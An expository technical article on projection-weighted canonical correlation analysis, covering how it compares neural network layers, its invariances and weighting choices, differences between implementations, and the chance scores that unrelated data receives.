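# Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis and the comparison of trained and untrained neural networks

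## Comparing the internal activity of two networks

Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) measures the similarity between artificial neural networks. A researcher feeds the same inputs to two networks, records the activity of one layer in each, and calculates a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfect linear match. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) introduced PWCCA as a refinement of canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method for relating two sets of measurements.

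One of their experiments shows how such a score can be used. They trained five networks to classify small photographs with the correct labels, and five more with scrambled labels, which a network can only memorise. All ten fitted their training data almost perfectly, but in the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels resembled one another more than the networks trained on scrambled labels did.

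A score of this kind describes only internal activity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), distinguishes representational similarity, the similarity of activity inside the layers, from functional similarity, the similarity of outputs. Two networks can produce the same outputs from dissimilar internal activity, and a high representational score does not guarantee that two networks behave alike.

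### Layers and the activation matrix

An artificial neural network is a sequence of layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and each later layer receives the output of the one before. Each layer consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights. The number of neurons in a layer is its width, d.

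An activation matrix records the activations of one layer of a network over n inputs. It has n rows and d columns, where d is the number of neurons in the layer. Each row holds the whole layer's activations for one input, and each column holds one neuron's activations over all the inputs. The layer's representation is its activity over this fixed set of inputs, as recorded in the matrix. Two activation matrices are comparable if their rows stand for the same inputs in the same order, even if they have different numbers of columns.

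Researchers have some choice over what counts as one input. In networks for images, a neuron often produces a value at every position in the picture. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), an early study of matching between networks, treated each position as a separate sample, while Morcos and colleagues averaged over positions in their comparison of correct and scrambled labels. Networks for text have a set of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a modest collection of sentences can produce a very long matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) used 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences in one comparison of translation networks.

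The table below gives an invented activation matrix for four inputs and two neurons, followed by three altered copies. Every column sums to zero because researchers normally subtract each neuron's average before comparing layers.

| Input | Original layer | Reordered copy | Rotated copy | Mixed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, −4 | 5, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 4, 3 | 5, 10 |
| 3 | −5, 5 | 5, −5 | 1, 7 | 0, 10 |
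| 4 | 0, −10 | −10, 0 | −8, −6 | −10, −20 |

The reordered copy swaps the two neurons. In the rotated copy, the first neuron is 0.6 times the original first plus 0.8 times the original second, and the second is −0.8 times the original first plus 0.6 times the original second. This rotates the four points by about 53 degrees around the origin. In the mixed copy, the first neuron is the sum of the two originals, and the second is twice the original second. Anyone who knows how a copy was made can recover the original numbers from it exactly.

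### Why neurons have no fixed counterparts

Comparing two layers by matching neurons with the same number fails because the numbering is arbitrary. As Li and colleagues point out, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their outgoing weights, leaves the network's computation unchanged.

Searching for the best one-to-one pairing of neurons between two networks can still leave some neurons without a close match. Li and colleagues tried this with four image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same data from different random initial weights. The four were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. In the first layer, the best-matched pairs of neurons had correlations near 1, but the worst-matched pairs reached only about 0.3. One explanation they suggest is that a network might use six neurons to cover some family of patterns, such as human faces, where another uses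 five. One-to-one pairing would then leave the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated partner.

The shortage of counterparts seems more severe in language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that started from different random weights, using activations over 100 million tokens. The baseline was the best correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. In the medium-sized version, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had counterparts whose correlation beat this baseline by more than 0.5. In the small version, 4.16 per cent did. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, few neurons met it even though the models shared a design and training data, which is about the most favourable case for finding counterparts.

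Two layers can hold the same information even when their individual neurons don't match. The rotated copy in the table keeps all the information in the original layer, but neither of its first two neurons is a good counterpart to the original first neuron. The correlations are 0.15 with the first and −0.74 with the second.

Linearly mixing a layer's activations need not change what the rest of the network computes, as long as the mixing can be undone. Let X be the activation matrix and W the weights of the next layer, which first computes the product XW. If X is replaced by XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights are changed to A⁻¹W, the product is (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW, so everything downstream stays the same. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* that two groups of neurons are essentially learning the same representation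 if their activations differ only by an affine map, meaning a linear mixture plus a constant.

The argument concerns what a later layer could read, and applies less to what a network could have produced. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) worked out which changes to each component of a Transformer, the design behind most language models, leave its function intact. When the common GELU nonlinearity acts on each feed-forward neuron separately, the neurons can be reordered but not otherwise mixed. The residual stream, a running total that each component reads and adds to, can be rotated. Arbitrary invertible maps preserve the function only in linear parts, such as the products of weights inside the attention mechanism. A freely mixed copy of a layer may therefore carry the same information even though no network of that design would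 produce it.

### Invariance

A similarity measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either activation matrix does not change the score. The choice of invariances determines which representations count as the same, because the score cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by such a transformation.

Nearly everyone accepts that a comparison of two layers should be invariant to permutation, meaning that reordering the columns has no effect. Two layers are then the same if they contain the same neurons, whatever their order.

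A measure that is invariant to rotation gives the same result when X is replaced by XQ, where Q is any orthogonal matrix (QᵀQ is the identity). These changes include reflections and reorderings as well as rotations proper, and they preserve every distance and angle between inputs. In the original layer of the table, input 1 is 11.2 units from both input 3 and input 4, and the same holds in the reordered and rotated copies. Under this invariance, two layers count as the same if they arrange the inputs in the same shape. Most measures are also unaffected by uniform rescaling, which changes the shape's size without distorting it.

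Under a measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps, two layers can count as the same even if the relative distances between inputs differ. In the mixed copy, input 1 is still 11.2 units from input 3 but 25 from input 4. The measure requires only that if some weighted sum of neurons in one layer tracks a property of the inputs, some weighted sum in the other layer tracks it equally well.

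Researchers disagree about whether this last invariance is desirable. The calculation with A and A⁻¹ above is the argument for it. Against it, Kornblith and colleagues first prove that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, an invariant measure gives the same result for every layer of full rank. With four inputs and four linearly independent neurons, for example, some mixture of the neurons reproduces any column of four numbers, so the measure can't distinguish one such layer from another. Second, they argue that the invariance discards information about scale that matters in practice. Networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, learn fastest along the directions in which activity varies most, and networks with different random initial weights tend to share these directions. A fully invariant measure scores a pair of networks that share only high-variance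 directions no higher than a pair that share only low-variance ones.

The first objection is a theorem, and the only remedy is to use many more inputs than neurons. Whether the second objection matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher can ignore scale when asking what a linear classifier could in principle extract from a layer, but probably should not when asking whether two networks organise their inputs alike.

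PWCCA takes a weighted average of canonical correlations, which are invariant to invertible maps of either layer. It gives more weight to correlations that account for more of one chosen layer's activity, and rotating that layer or stretching it unevenly changes the weights. Kornblith and colleagues therefore describe PWCCA as invariant to uniform rescaling but not to rotation or invertible maps. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues say it isn't invariant even to permutation, which looks like a mistake because each weight is a sum over neurons, and their order doesn't affect the sum.

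### Pre-trained, untrained and randomly started networks

A network's weights usually start at random values, and training adjusts them using data. An untrained network still has its random initial weights, but it already has an architecture, meaning its arrangement of layers and connections, and it turns inputs into activations.

A pre-trained network has already been trained on a large general dataset. A standard example is BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words in large collections of text. Fine-tuning trains such a network further on a new task, usually with far less data. The natural comparison for a fine-tuned network is a random start, a network of the same architecture that learns the new task from random initial weights. In many papers, such a network is described as "trained from scratch".

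An untrained network keeps its random initial weights, while a network with a random start is trained from them. Comparing a fine-tuned network with one trained from a random start tests whether pre-training helped with the new task, and both networks have learned by then. Comparing a pre-trained network with an untrained one tests how similar their activity is when only one of them has learned anything.

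The term "randomly initialized" can be confusing because the field uses it for both trained and untrained networks. *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (Kao and Lee, 2021), which gave protein sequences to BERT, uses it both for networks trained on the protein tasks and for untrained networks compared with BERT by PWCCA. A low score against an untrained network is not evidence about how BERT differs from a network that learned proteins from scratch.

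Protein sequences are unfamiliar data for BERT, meaning that its pre-training included no inputs of that kind. Kao and Lee assigned each of the 20 amino acids to an arbitrary piece of a word in BERT's vocabulary, so the network received strings it could process but that had none of the order of a language. Small photographs are much less unfamiliar to a network pre-trained on large ones than protein sequences are to BERT.

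### What a score of 0.6 could mean

Suppose that two language models, pre-trained on different collections of text but never on proteins, receive the same few thousand protein sequences, and that PWCCA gives their final layers a score of 0.6. Four things could have produced this score, one of which is that both models learned something from text that is general enough to apply to proteins.

Chance also affects similarity scores, since two unrelated activation matrices still score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows for a range of similarity measures that this chance score rises as layers grow wider relative to the number of inputs. Judging whether a score of 0.6 is high therefore requires knowing the chance score.

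The two models also processed the same sequences. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in almost any network, at least in the early layers, and this alone makes two networks' representations agree. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random image networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a pre-trained one, then compared the first layers on 20 photographs using CKA (centred kernel alignment), which measures whether the same inputs lie close together in both layers. The random pair scored 0.99, while a pre-trained network and its fine-tuned version scored 0.95. After Cui and colleagues subtracted the part of the similarity that they could predict from the raw images, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. Shared inputs can therefore raise a similarity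 score considerably, although this test used CKA rather than PWCCA, and comparing first layers on only 20 images is close to a worst case.

Similarity also varies with architecture. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compared trained vision models on images unlike their training data and found high similarity among Transformers and among convolutional networks, but low similarity between the two families. Training methods shared within a family could explain some of this. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) provides more direct evidence by measuring how often two networks place the same inputs next to each other. Across pairs of model families, agreement between networks with random weights correlated with agreement between their pre-trained versions, at 0.69 for vision and 0.91 for text. Something present before training evidently persists through it, or is at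 least correlated with whatever makes trained networks alike.

Architecture mattered less in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which broke the activity of 162 vision models into separate dimensions and counted how often each one reappeared in other models. Differences in architecture did not explain which dimensions recurred. The most widespread dimensions mostly grouped images by what they depict, such as animals or food, and untrained networks scored near the bottom on this measure of recurrence. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained on two different sets of photographs had similar early layers and were much less similar to untrained networks. Networks can therefore share learned structure even when they learned from different data. In both studies, though, the networks were trained and tested on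 photographs.

The four sources can act together, and there is no reason to expect their effects to be additive, because an architecture has its effect by transforming the inputs that the two networks share. A score of 0.6 is realistic, since BERT scored 0.598 against an untrained network on one of the protein datasets that Kao and Lee used.

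## How PWCCA turns two layers into one score

PWCCA first uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to find pairs of linear combinations, one from each layer, and computes each pair's correlation. It then takes a weighted average of the correlations. A score of 0.6 could come from hundreds of pairs that all correlate at about 0.6, or from a few heavily weighted pairs that correlate almost perfectly and hundreds of lightly weighted ones that barely correlate.

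### Canonical correlations

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers over the same n inputs. CCA finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. These two sums are the first pair of canonical variates, and their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. Each variate is a column of n numbers, one for each input, so it resembles the activity of an extra neuron. CCA then finds the next most correlated pair, with each new variate uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer. It stops after c pairs, where c is the smaller of the two layers' widths.

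Linear algebra gives all the pairs at once, so no trial and error is necessary. The calculation that Morcos and colleagues set out has five steps:

1. Centre both matrices by subtracting each neuron's average.
2. Whiten each matrix, which means mixing and rescaling its columns until they are uncorrelated with one another and all have length 1. For X the result is X̂ = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and for Y it is Ŷ = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2).
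3. Multiply the two to get the whitened cross-covariance, X̂ᵀŶ. Each entry is the correlation between one whitened column of X and one of Y.
4. Take the singular value decomposition, X̂ᵀŶ = UΛVᵀ. U and V have orthonormal columns, and the diagonal of Λ holds the canonical correlations from largest to smallest.
5. Multiply X̂ by the i-th column of U to get the variate hᵢ, and Ŷ by the i-th column of V to get its partner gᵢ.

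Whitening discards all information about scale, so a direction with a millionth of a layer's variance ends up with the same variance as one that had half of it. This is why the correlations are invariant to invertible linear maps. For any invertible matrix A, X and XA contain the same possible weighted sums, so CCA finds the same best pairs in both.

Morcos and colleagues demonstrated the invariance on a small recurrent network, which updates an internal state step by step. They chose weights that rotated the state at each step. CCA matched the state at every step to the final one, whereas cosine and Euclidean distance largely failed to detect the relationship. The results were the same after they added a random nonlinear term, even with a coefficient of 100.

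Whitening also magnifies noise. Kornblith and colleagues note that when a layer's largest and smallest directions differ greatly in size, small disturbances can change the canonical correlations considerably.

### The plain mean and SVCCA

The simplest way to get one score from c correlations is to take their mean, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_c)/c. Some researchers average the squares instead, which reduces the contribution of weak correlations. For correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.50 and the mean square is 0.41.

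Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) for comparing network layers. SVCCA first breaks each layer into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance, and keeps enough of them to account for a fixed share of the total variance, usually 99 per cent. It then runs CCA on the remaining components and takes the unweighted mean of the resulting correlations. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to follow layers through training and found that those nearest the input settled into their final form first.

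SVCCA's filter either keeps a direction or drops it. Suppose two layers each have one direction of size 3 and another of size 1, and the large directions correlate at 0.9 and the small ones at 0.1. Variance is proportional to the square of size, so the large direction has 90 per cent of it. With a threshold of 99 per cent, SVCCA keeps both directions and the score is their average correlation, 0.50, but with a threshold of 85 per cent it keeps only the large one and the score is 0.90.

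In another variation, the SVCCA function in Ecco, a library for examining language models, keeps 20 directions by default, regardless of how much of the variance they hold. The library's documentation, *Analysis*, warns that the score is meaningful only if this number is chosen appropriately.

The CCA step of SVCCA is invariant to affine transformations, but the filter is not, because stretching a low-variance direction can lift it over the threshold. Raghu and colleagues described SVCCA as invariant to affine transformations. Kornblith and colleagues call it invariant to invertible linear maps only if the filter keeps the same subspace, and Klabunde and colleagues list it as not invariant to them.

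### Why Morcos and colleagues replaced the mean

Morcos and colleagues objected that the mean treats all c variates as equally important to the layer. Earlier research had found that networks perform well without using all of a layer's dimensions. If the unused dimensions differ at random between two networks, the mean makes the networks look less alike than they are.

Morcos and colleagues studied a convolutional network trained on small photographs and recurrent language models trained on two collections of text. They used CCA to compare a layer at various points in training with the same layer at the end. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing when each network already performed about as well as it ever would. They inferred that the directions that were still changing were unnecessary for good performance.

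Morcos and colleagues then ran CCA between a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through, and picked out the 100 variates with the highest correlations and the 100 with the lowest. The most correlated variates remained well matched to the layer for the rest of training, while the least correlated ones quickly lost their correlation with it. They called the stable variates signal and the drifting ones noise.

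Part of this contrast follows from the selection, because the groups were chosen by their correlation at the halfway point. The stable group's match at the end is a real finding, because the selection does not guarantee it. "Noise" is a stronger word than the experiment justifies. If a direction drifts while accuracy stays constant, the network did not depend on its exact earlier form, but removing the direction might still harm performance.

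The experiment also supports the remedy only indirectly, because it sorted directions by stability, whereas projection weights depend on how much of the layer's activity each direction accounts for. To connect the two, Morcos and colleagues hypothesized that variates that account for more of the activity are probably more important. A conference reviewer who otherwise found the method convincing remarked that the paper left the relationship between stability and importance unexplored.

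They also considered Bartlett's test, an older statistical procedure that estimates how many canonical correlations are larger than chance would produce. The score could then be the mean of only those correlations. They set the test aside because it takes a lot of computation. That seems a pity, since the test, unlike projection weighting, deals directly with chance correlation.

### Projection weights

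Let zⱼ be the j-th column of the centred matrix X, the activity of neuron j over all the inputs. The dot product hᵢ · zⱼ measures how much of variate i is present in neuron j, and is called its loading here. The raw weight of variate i is the sum of its loadings over the layer's neurons, ignoring signs:

α̃ᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · zⱼ|

Dividing each raw weight by their total gives projection weights αᵢ that sum to 1. The PWCCA score is then

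α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + α_cρ_c

and the PWCCA distance is 1 minus this score. Before computing the loadings, Morcos and colleagues orthonormalise the variates by the Gram–Schmidt method, which removes from each variate any overlap with the earlier ones and resets its length to 1. In exact arithmetic this would change nothing, but rounding errors accumulate in the earlier steps.

For example, two layers of two neurons each might have canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, with 3h₁ as the first neuron of layer X and 1h₂ as the second.

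| | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Loading on neuron 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Loading on neuron 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Raw weight | 3 | 1 |
| Projection weight | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with an unweighted mean of 0.50. If the scales are swapped, so that the neurons are 1h₁ and 3h₂, the score falls to 0.30, even though the canonical correlations are the same. PWCCA weights are also less uneven than weights based on variance would be. In the table, h₁ has nine times the variance of h₂ but only three times the weight.

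Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial data with a known answer. Each of the two layers had 200 neurons and 2,000 data points. In the first layer, k neurons carried random signal and the rest carried weaker random noise, with k varied from 20 to 199. The second layer contained a rotated copy of the same signal and fresh noise. The k signal directions match perfectly, so the plain mean would be k/200 if the noise were uncorrelated, or 0.10 for k = 20, though chance correlation makes it higher in practice. The plain mean fell sharply as the share of signal shrank, while PWCCA was largely robust and SVCCA came in between.

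The test favours the weighting because it was designed with noise weaker than the signal. Morcos and colleagues defend this as typical of real networks, citing compression research in which removing small components does little damage. Even under this assumption, many small directions can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose for simplicity that a layer has 200 neurons, that each variate coincides with one neuron, and that the noise neurons are a tenth the size of the signal neurons. With 100 signal neurons, the signal gets 100/(100 + 10), or 91 per cent of the weight. With 20, it gets 20/(20 + 18), or 53 per cent. If two networks shared only their small directions, the weighting would push the score down, as it did in the example with swapped scales.

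A reviewer asked whether SVCCA could have produced the paper's findings about real networks. Morcos and colleagues report some relevant comparisons with the unweighted mean. For the networks trained on correct and scrambled labels, the unweighted mean showed the same broad pattern, except that it did not show networks trained on correct labels becoming more alike in the last two layers. For a deeper recurrent language model, the choice of average noticeably changed which layers appeared to settle first.

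Another reviewer asked why weighting was necessary if SVCCA already removes the noise. In their comparison of correct and scrambled labels, Morcos and colleagues removed low-variance noise with a threshold and then applied projection weights, so weighting did not entirely replace filtering even in their own work.

### Which layer supplies the weights

The loadings in the formula all come from X. Layer Y helps determine the correlations and the variates, but the size of its directions does not affect the score. Suppose that the neurons of Y in the worked example are 1g₁ and 3g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the partners of h₁ and h₂. Then the same two layers have a score of 0.70 with weights from X and 0.30 with weights from Y.

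Both numbers are correct. The first measures how well Y matches the directions that dominate X, and the second measures how well X matches the directions that dominate Y. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry in a footnote, where they call their measure a pseudo-distance. The asymmetry deserves more prominence, particularly when comparing a trained network with an untrained one, because we have no reason to expect the same directions to dominate both.

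Kornblith et al. and Klabunde et al. both let X be the narrower layer. This rule works only when the widths differ, so it doesn't determine X for corresponding layers of two networks with the same architecture. In one test, Kornblith et al. avoided the choice by computing the score with each layer as X and adding the two results. The R package documented in RDocumentation's *pwcca* returns a symmetric table of scores for a set of layers, which the 2018 formula doesn't produce without some extra step of this kind.

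Unequal widths create a different problem. Suppose that X has 100 neurons and Y has a single neuron, an exact copy of one of them. The only pair of variates has a correlation of 1 and receives all the weight, so the PWCCA score is 1 whichever layer supplies the weights. In general, a score of 1 means that the narrower layer can be reconstructed from the wider one. Ecco's documentation says that a score of 1 means the two matrices are linear transformations of each other, but this follows only if they have the same number of independent directions.

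### What a linear map changes

An invertible linear map of X does not change the canonical correlations. If no two correlations are equal, it also preserves the variates, except possibly their signs. But it does change the neurons, and therefore their loadings. In the worked example, multiplying the second neuron by 9 changes the loadings from 3 and 1 to 3 and 9, which lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.30.

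A rotation is a milder change, but it can also alter the score. In this example, the correlations are still 0.9 and 0.1, the first neuron is 3h₁ + 0.707h₂, and the second is 0.707h₂. The table shows the effect of rotating the two neurons by 45 degrees.

| | Loadings of h₁ | Loadings of h₂ | Raw weights | PWCCA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | 3, 0 | 0.707, 0.707 | 3, 1.414 | 0.644 |
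| After rotation | 2.121, −2.121 | 1, 0 | 4.243, 1 | 0.747 |

The score changes because a sum of absolute values is larger when a variate is spread over many neurons. A variate of size 1 has a raw weight of 1 if it is confined to a single neuron, but a raw weight of 10 if it is spread evenly over 100 neurons, with a loading of 0.1 on each.

This sensitivity is hard to justify for the residual stream of a Transformer, which can be rotated without changing the network's function. Two networks with identical behaviour could therefore get different PWCCA scores against a third. The effect may often be small. Kornblith and colleagues tested how often each measure matched a layer in one translation network to its counterpart in another, before and after a step that multiplies every neuron by its own learned scale. Plain CCA succeeded in 85.3 per cent of cases both times, as it must, because it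 is invariant to such scaling. PWCCA went from 88.5 to 88.9 per cent. This is only weak evidence that the effect is small, because the scores can change while the success rate stays nearly constant.

Two kinds of comparison are unaffected. An invertible map of Y has no effect when the weights come from X, because the loadings don't involve Y's neurons. A layer also always scores 1 against an invertible linear copy of itself, because all the correlations are 1 and so is any weighted average of them. The rotated and mixed copies of the four-input layer shown earlier would both score 1 against the original.

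This second property can mislead when PWCCA is applied to a network's outputs. In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared networks produced by two methods for learning new categories from a few examples. The PWCCA distance between the networks' final classification layers was close to zero, so they concluded that the networks made similar predictions. But swapping one network's "cat" and "dog" outputs is an invertible linear map, so it would leave the distance unchanged while turning every "cat" prediction into "dog" and every "dog" prediction into "cat". Klabunde and colleagues warn against using representational measures on outputs for this reason. Miranda and colleagues also found that the two methods reached similar accuracy, which is better evidence for their conclusion, although networks with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes.

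The rotation example also confirms that Klabunde and colleagues are wrong to list PWCCA as not invariant to permutation. Swapping the two neurons before the rotation changes the loadings of h₁ from (3, 0) to (0, 3) and leaves those of h₂ unchanged, so the raw weights are still 3 and 1.414 and the score is still 0.644. The rest of the survey's invariance table agrees with the formula.

The table doesn't cover equal correlations. If two pairs of variates have exactly the same correlation, CCA can rotate them among themselves without making the match any worse, so the choice of variates is arbitrary. That choice can change their combined weight, and also the score if other pairs have different correlations. Exact ties are unlikely in real activations, but the artificial test above has k tied pairs, because every signal direction has a correlation of 1.

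### The link to linear regression

Kornblith and colleagues showed that a small change turns PWCCA into a familiar statistic. Square the loadings before adding them, and square the correlations before averaging:

R² = Σᵢ α′ᵢρᵢ² / Σᵢ α′ᵢ, where α′ᵢ = Σⱼ (hᵢ · zⱼ)²

If X is no wider than Y, the result is the R-squared of a linear regression, which is the share of X's total variance that the best linear prediction from Y explains. The squared loadings of a variate add up to the variance of X along that variate, and Y can predict a fraction ρᵢ² of it. Adding up the predictable parts and dividing by the total variance therefore gives R-squared.

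Squaring also removes the dependence on rotation. In the rotation example, the squared loadings of h₁ add up to 9 and those of h₂ to 1, before and after the neurons are rotated. R-squared is therefore 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73 in both cases, while the PWCCA score rises from 0.644 to 0.747. R-squared still depends on which layer is being predicted, and stretching X unevenly still changes it. But it is easy to interpret, and it's hard to see what PWCCA gains by using absolute values instead.

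A PWCCA score is an average of correlations, not a share of variance. If every canonical correlation were 0.6, the score would also be 0.6, but Y would explain only 36 per cent of the variance in X.

### Differences between implementations

Google's repository *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), read-only since January 2023, contains code for both the SVCCA and PWCCA papers. Its main script returns the individual canonical correlations and directions, so a researcher can see whether a score comes from a few strong matches or many moderate ones. Ecco's PWCCA function returns only the final score.

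Some later definitions use different weights. In their paper on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Gröger and colleagues define the raw weight of a variate as the sum of its absolute values over the n inputs. They attribute this to the reference implementation of Morcos and colleagues, but it differs from the formula in the 2018 paper, which also includes the neurons' activations.

The difference is large if the variates have unit length, as they do in the 2018 method. For a variate of length 1 whose values follow a bell curve, the absolute values add up to about 0.8√n, or roughly 36 for 2,000 inputs, however much of the layer's activity the variate accounts for. All the weights are then nearly equal, so the score is close to the plain mean. In the worked example it is about 0.50, while the 2018 formula gives 0.70.

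The weights can still differ if the variates have differently shaped distributions. A variate that is near zero for most inputs and large for a few has a smaller sum, and so a smaller weight, than one that varies evenly. This difference has little to do with how important the variate is to the layer. Gröger and colleagues write that their weighting favours directions with high variance, but that would be true only if the variates kept their original scale, which whitening removes. Little in their paper depends on this, because their main conclusions rest on other measures and they use PWCCA only in supplementary experiments.

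The code in Spectre's *Metrics Similarity* uses a third method, weighting each variate by its variance over the inputs. If the variates have unit length, their variances are equal and the result is the plain mean. For the two layers in the worked example, functions named PWCCA could therefore return 0.70, 0.50 or 0.30, depending on the weighting formula and on which layer the weights come from.

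## The score that unrelated data receives

Two unrelated layers of 768 neurons, the width of the standard BERT model, get a PWCCA score of about 0.55 by chance with 2,000 inputs and 0.24 with 10,000. The hypothetical score of 0.6 from earlier, for two language models given a few thousand protein sequences, could therefore be almost entirely due to chance.

### Why CCA finds correlation in noise

Two columns of 2,000 random numbers usually have a correlation within a few hundredths of zero. CCA, however, chooses 768 coefficients for each layer to make the correlation as high as possible, so it can fit accidental agreements among the 2,000 rows, much as a regression with hundreds of predictors can fit random outcomes. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), a review of the method, illustrates this with simulated independent data. The true correlations are all zero, but the ones CCA computes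 from the sample are "far from being zero".

Their average size has a simple formula. Let X and Y be independent matrices of Gaussian random numbers with n rows and widths d₁ and d₂, neither larger than n − 1.

1. Centring makes each column sum to zero, so every column is a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions.
2. Whitening turns X into d₁ perpendicular columns of length 1, and Y into d₂ such columns. Because the numbers are random, X's columns point in random directions relative to Y's.
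3. A vector of length 1 has squared coordinates that add up to 1. If its direction is random, each of the n − 1 squared coordinates averages 1/(n − 1). The part of the vector that lies in the d₂-dimensional space of Y's columns therefore has an average squared length of d₂/(n − 1).
4. Adding this up over the d₁ columns of X gives d₁d₂/(n − 1). The total is also the sum of the squared entries of the whitened cross-covariance, which Kornblith and colleagues show to be equal to the sum of the squared canonical correlations.

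On average, then,

ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_c² = d₁d₂/(n − 1)

The number of correlations is the smaller of the two widths, so their mean square is the larger width divided by n − 1. For two layers of equal width d, it is d/(n − 1).

It matters little that real activations are not Gaussian. For any two matrices, the sum of squared canonical correlations, averaged over all possible shuffles of the rows of Y, is exactly d₁d₂/(n − 1), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of linearly independent columns in the two matrices. How unevenly a layer's variance is spread over its directions also makes no difference, because whitening removes that information.

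The table applies the formula to two layers of 768 neurons. The last two columns come from the Wachter distribution, which describes the spread of squared canonical correlations between large independent matrices. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) gives its density and limits. For layers of equal width, the upper limit is 4q(1 − q), where q is approximately d/n, when q is below one half.

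| Inputs (n) | Root mean square correlation | Mean correlation | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The last column is useful to anyone whose software returns the individual correlations. A canonical correlation of 0.95 between two such layers is no evidence of a relationship when it is computed from 2,000 inputs, but a correlation of 0.3 is strong evidence when it is computed from 100,000 independent inputs.

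The chance score depends on the layer widths and the number of inputs, so a researcher can't reuse it for a comparison where these differ. A tutorial for the SVCCA code, reproduced in notebook.community's *001 Introduction*, compares two matrices of made-up data and presents their mean correlation, 0.2074, as a simple baseline for other results, but that baseline applies only to matrices of the same size.

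### Too few inputs

When both layers have at least n − 1 linearly independent neurons, each layer's columns span the whole space of n − 1 dimensions. Each layer can then produce any column the other can, so every canonical correlation is exactly 1, regardless of the data.

Some correlations reach 1 well before this. With 1,000 inputs, two layers of 768 neurons give two 768-dimensional subspaces of a 999-dimensional space. These must overlap in at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 dimensions, so at least 537 of the 768 canonical correlations are exactly 1. At this width, some correlations are forced to be 1 until there are 1,537 inputs.

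The theorem by Kornblith and colleagues extends the problem from CCA to any similarity measure s that is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument. If X₁ and X₂ are n × p matrices of rank n, which requires p ≥ n, then s(X₁, Z) = s(X₂, Z) for every Z. To prove this, add p − n rows to each matrix so that both become square and invertible. Multiplying the inverse of the first enlarged matrix by the second gives an invertible matrix A for which X₁A = X₂, so an invariant measure can't distinguish the two layers.

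PWCCA isn't invariant in this sense, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But at this width the canonical correlations it averages are all 1, so PWCCA also gives every pair of layers the same score. Centring removes one dimension, which lowers the critical width from n to n − 1.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are images in the training set. They find it somewhat unnatural for a similarity measure to require more examples than were used to train the network.

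### Why projection weights leave the chance score in place

Morcos and colleagues designed projection weighting to reduce the influence of noise, but it helps with only one kind. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) write in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model* that PWCCA has been found to be more robust to spurious correlations, which is true only for that kind of noise.

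When two layers differ only in small directions, the weights raise a plain mean that is too low, but they don't, on average, lower a score that chance has made too high. They could do that only if accidental correlations were concentrated in the layer's small directions. CCA whitens both layers before matching them, so an accidental match is as likely to involve a large direction of X as a small one. The best-matched and worst-matched variates therefore have the same expected weight, and the expected PWCCA score of unrelated Gaussian data equals the expected plain mean, however unevenly X's variance is spread across its directions.

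The same is true of the regression version of PWCCA, which gives the share of X's variance that Y predicts. If Y is pure noise with 768 columns and there are 2,000 inputs, that share averages 768/1,999, or 38 per cent, whether X's variance lies in five directions or hundreds.

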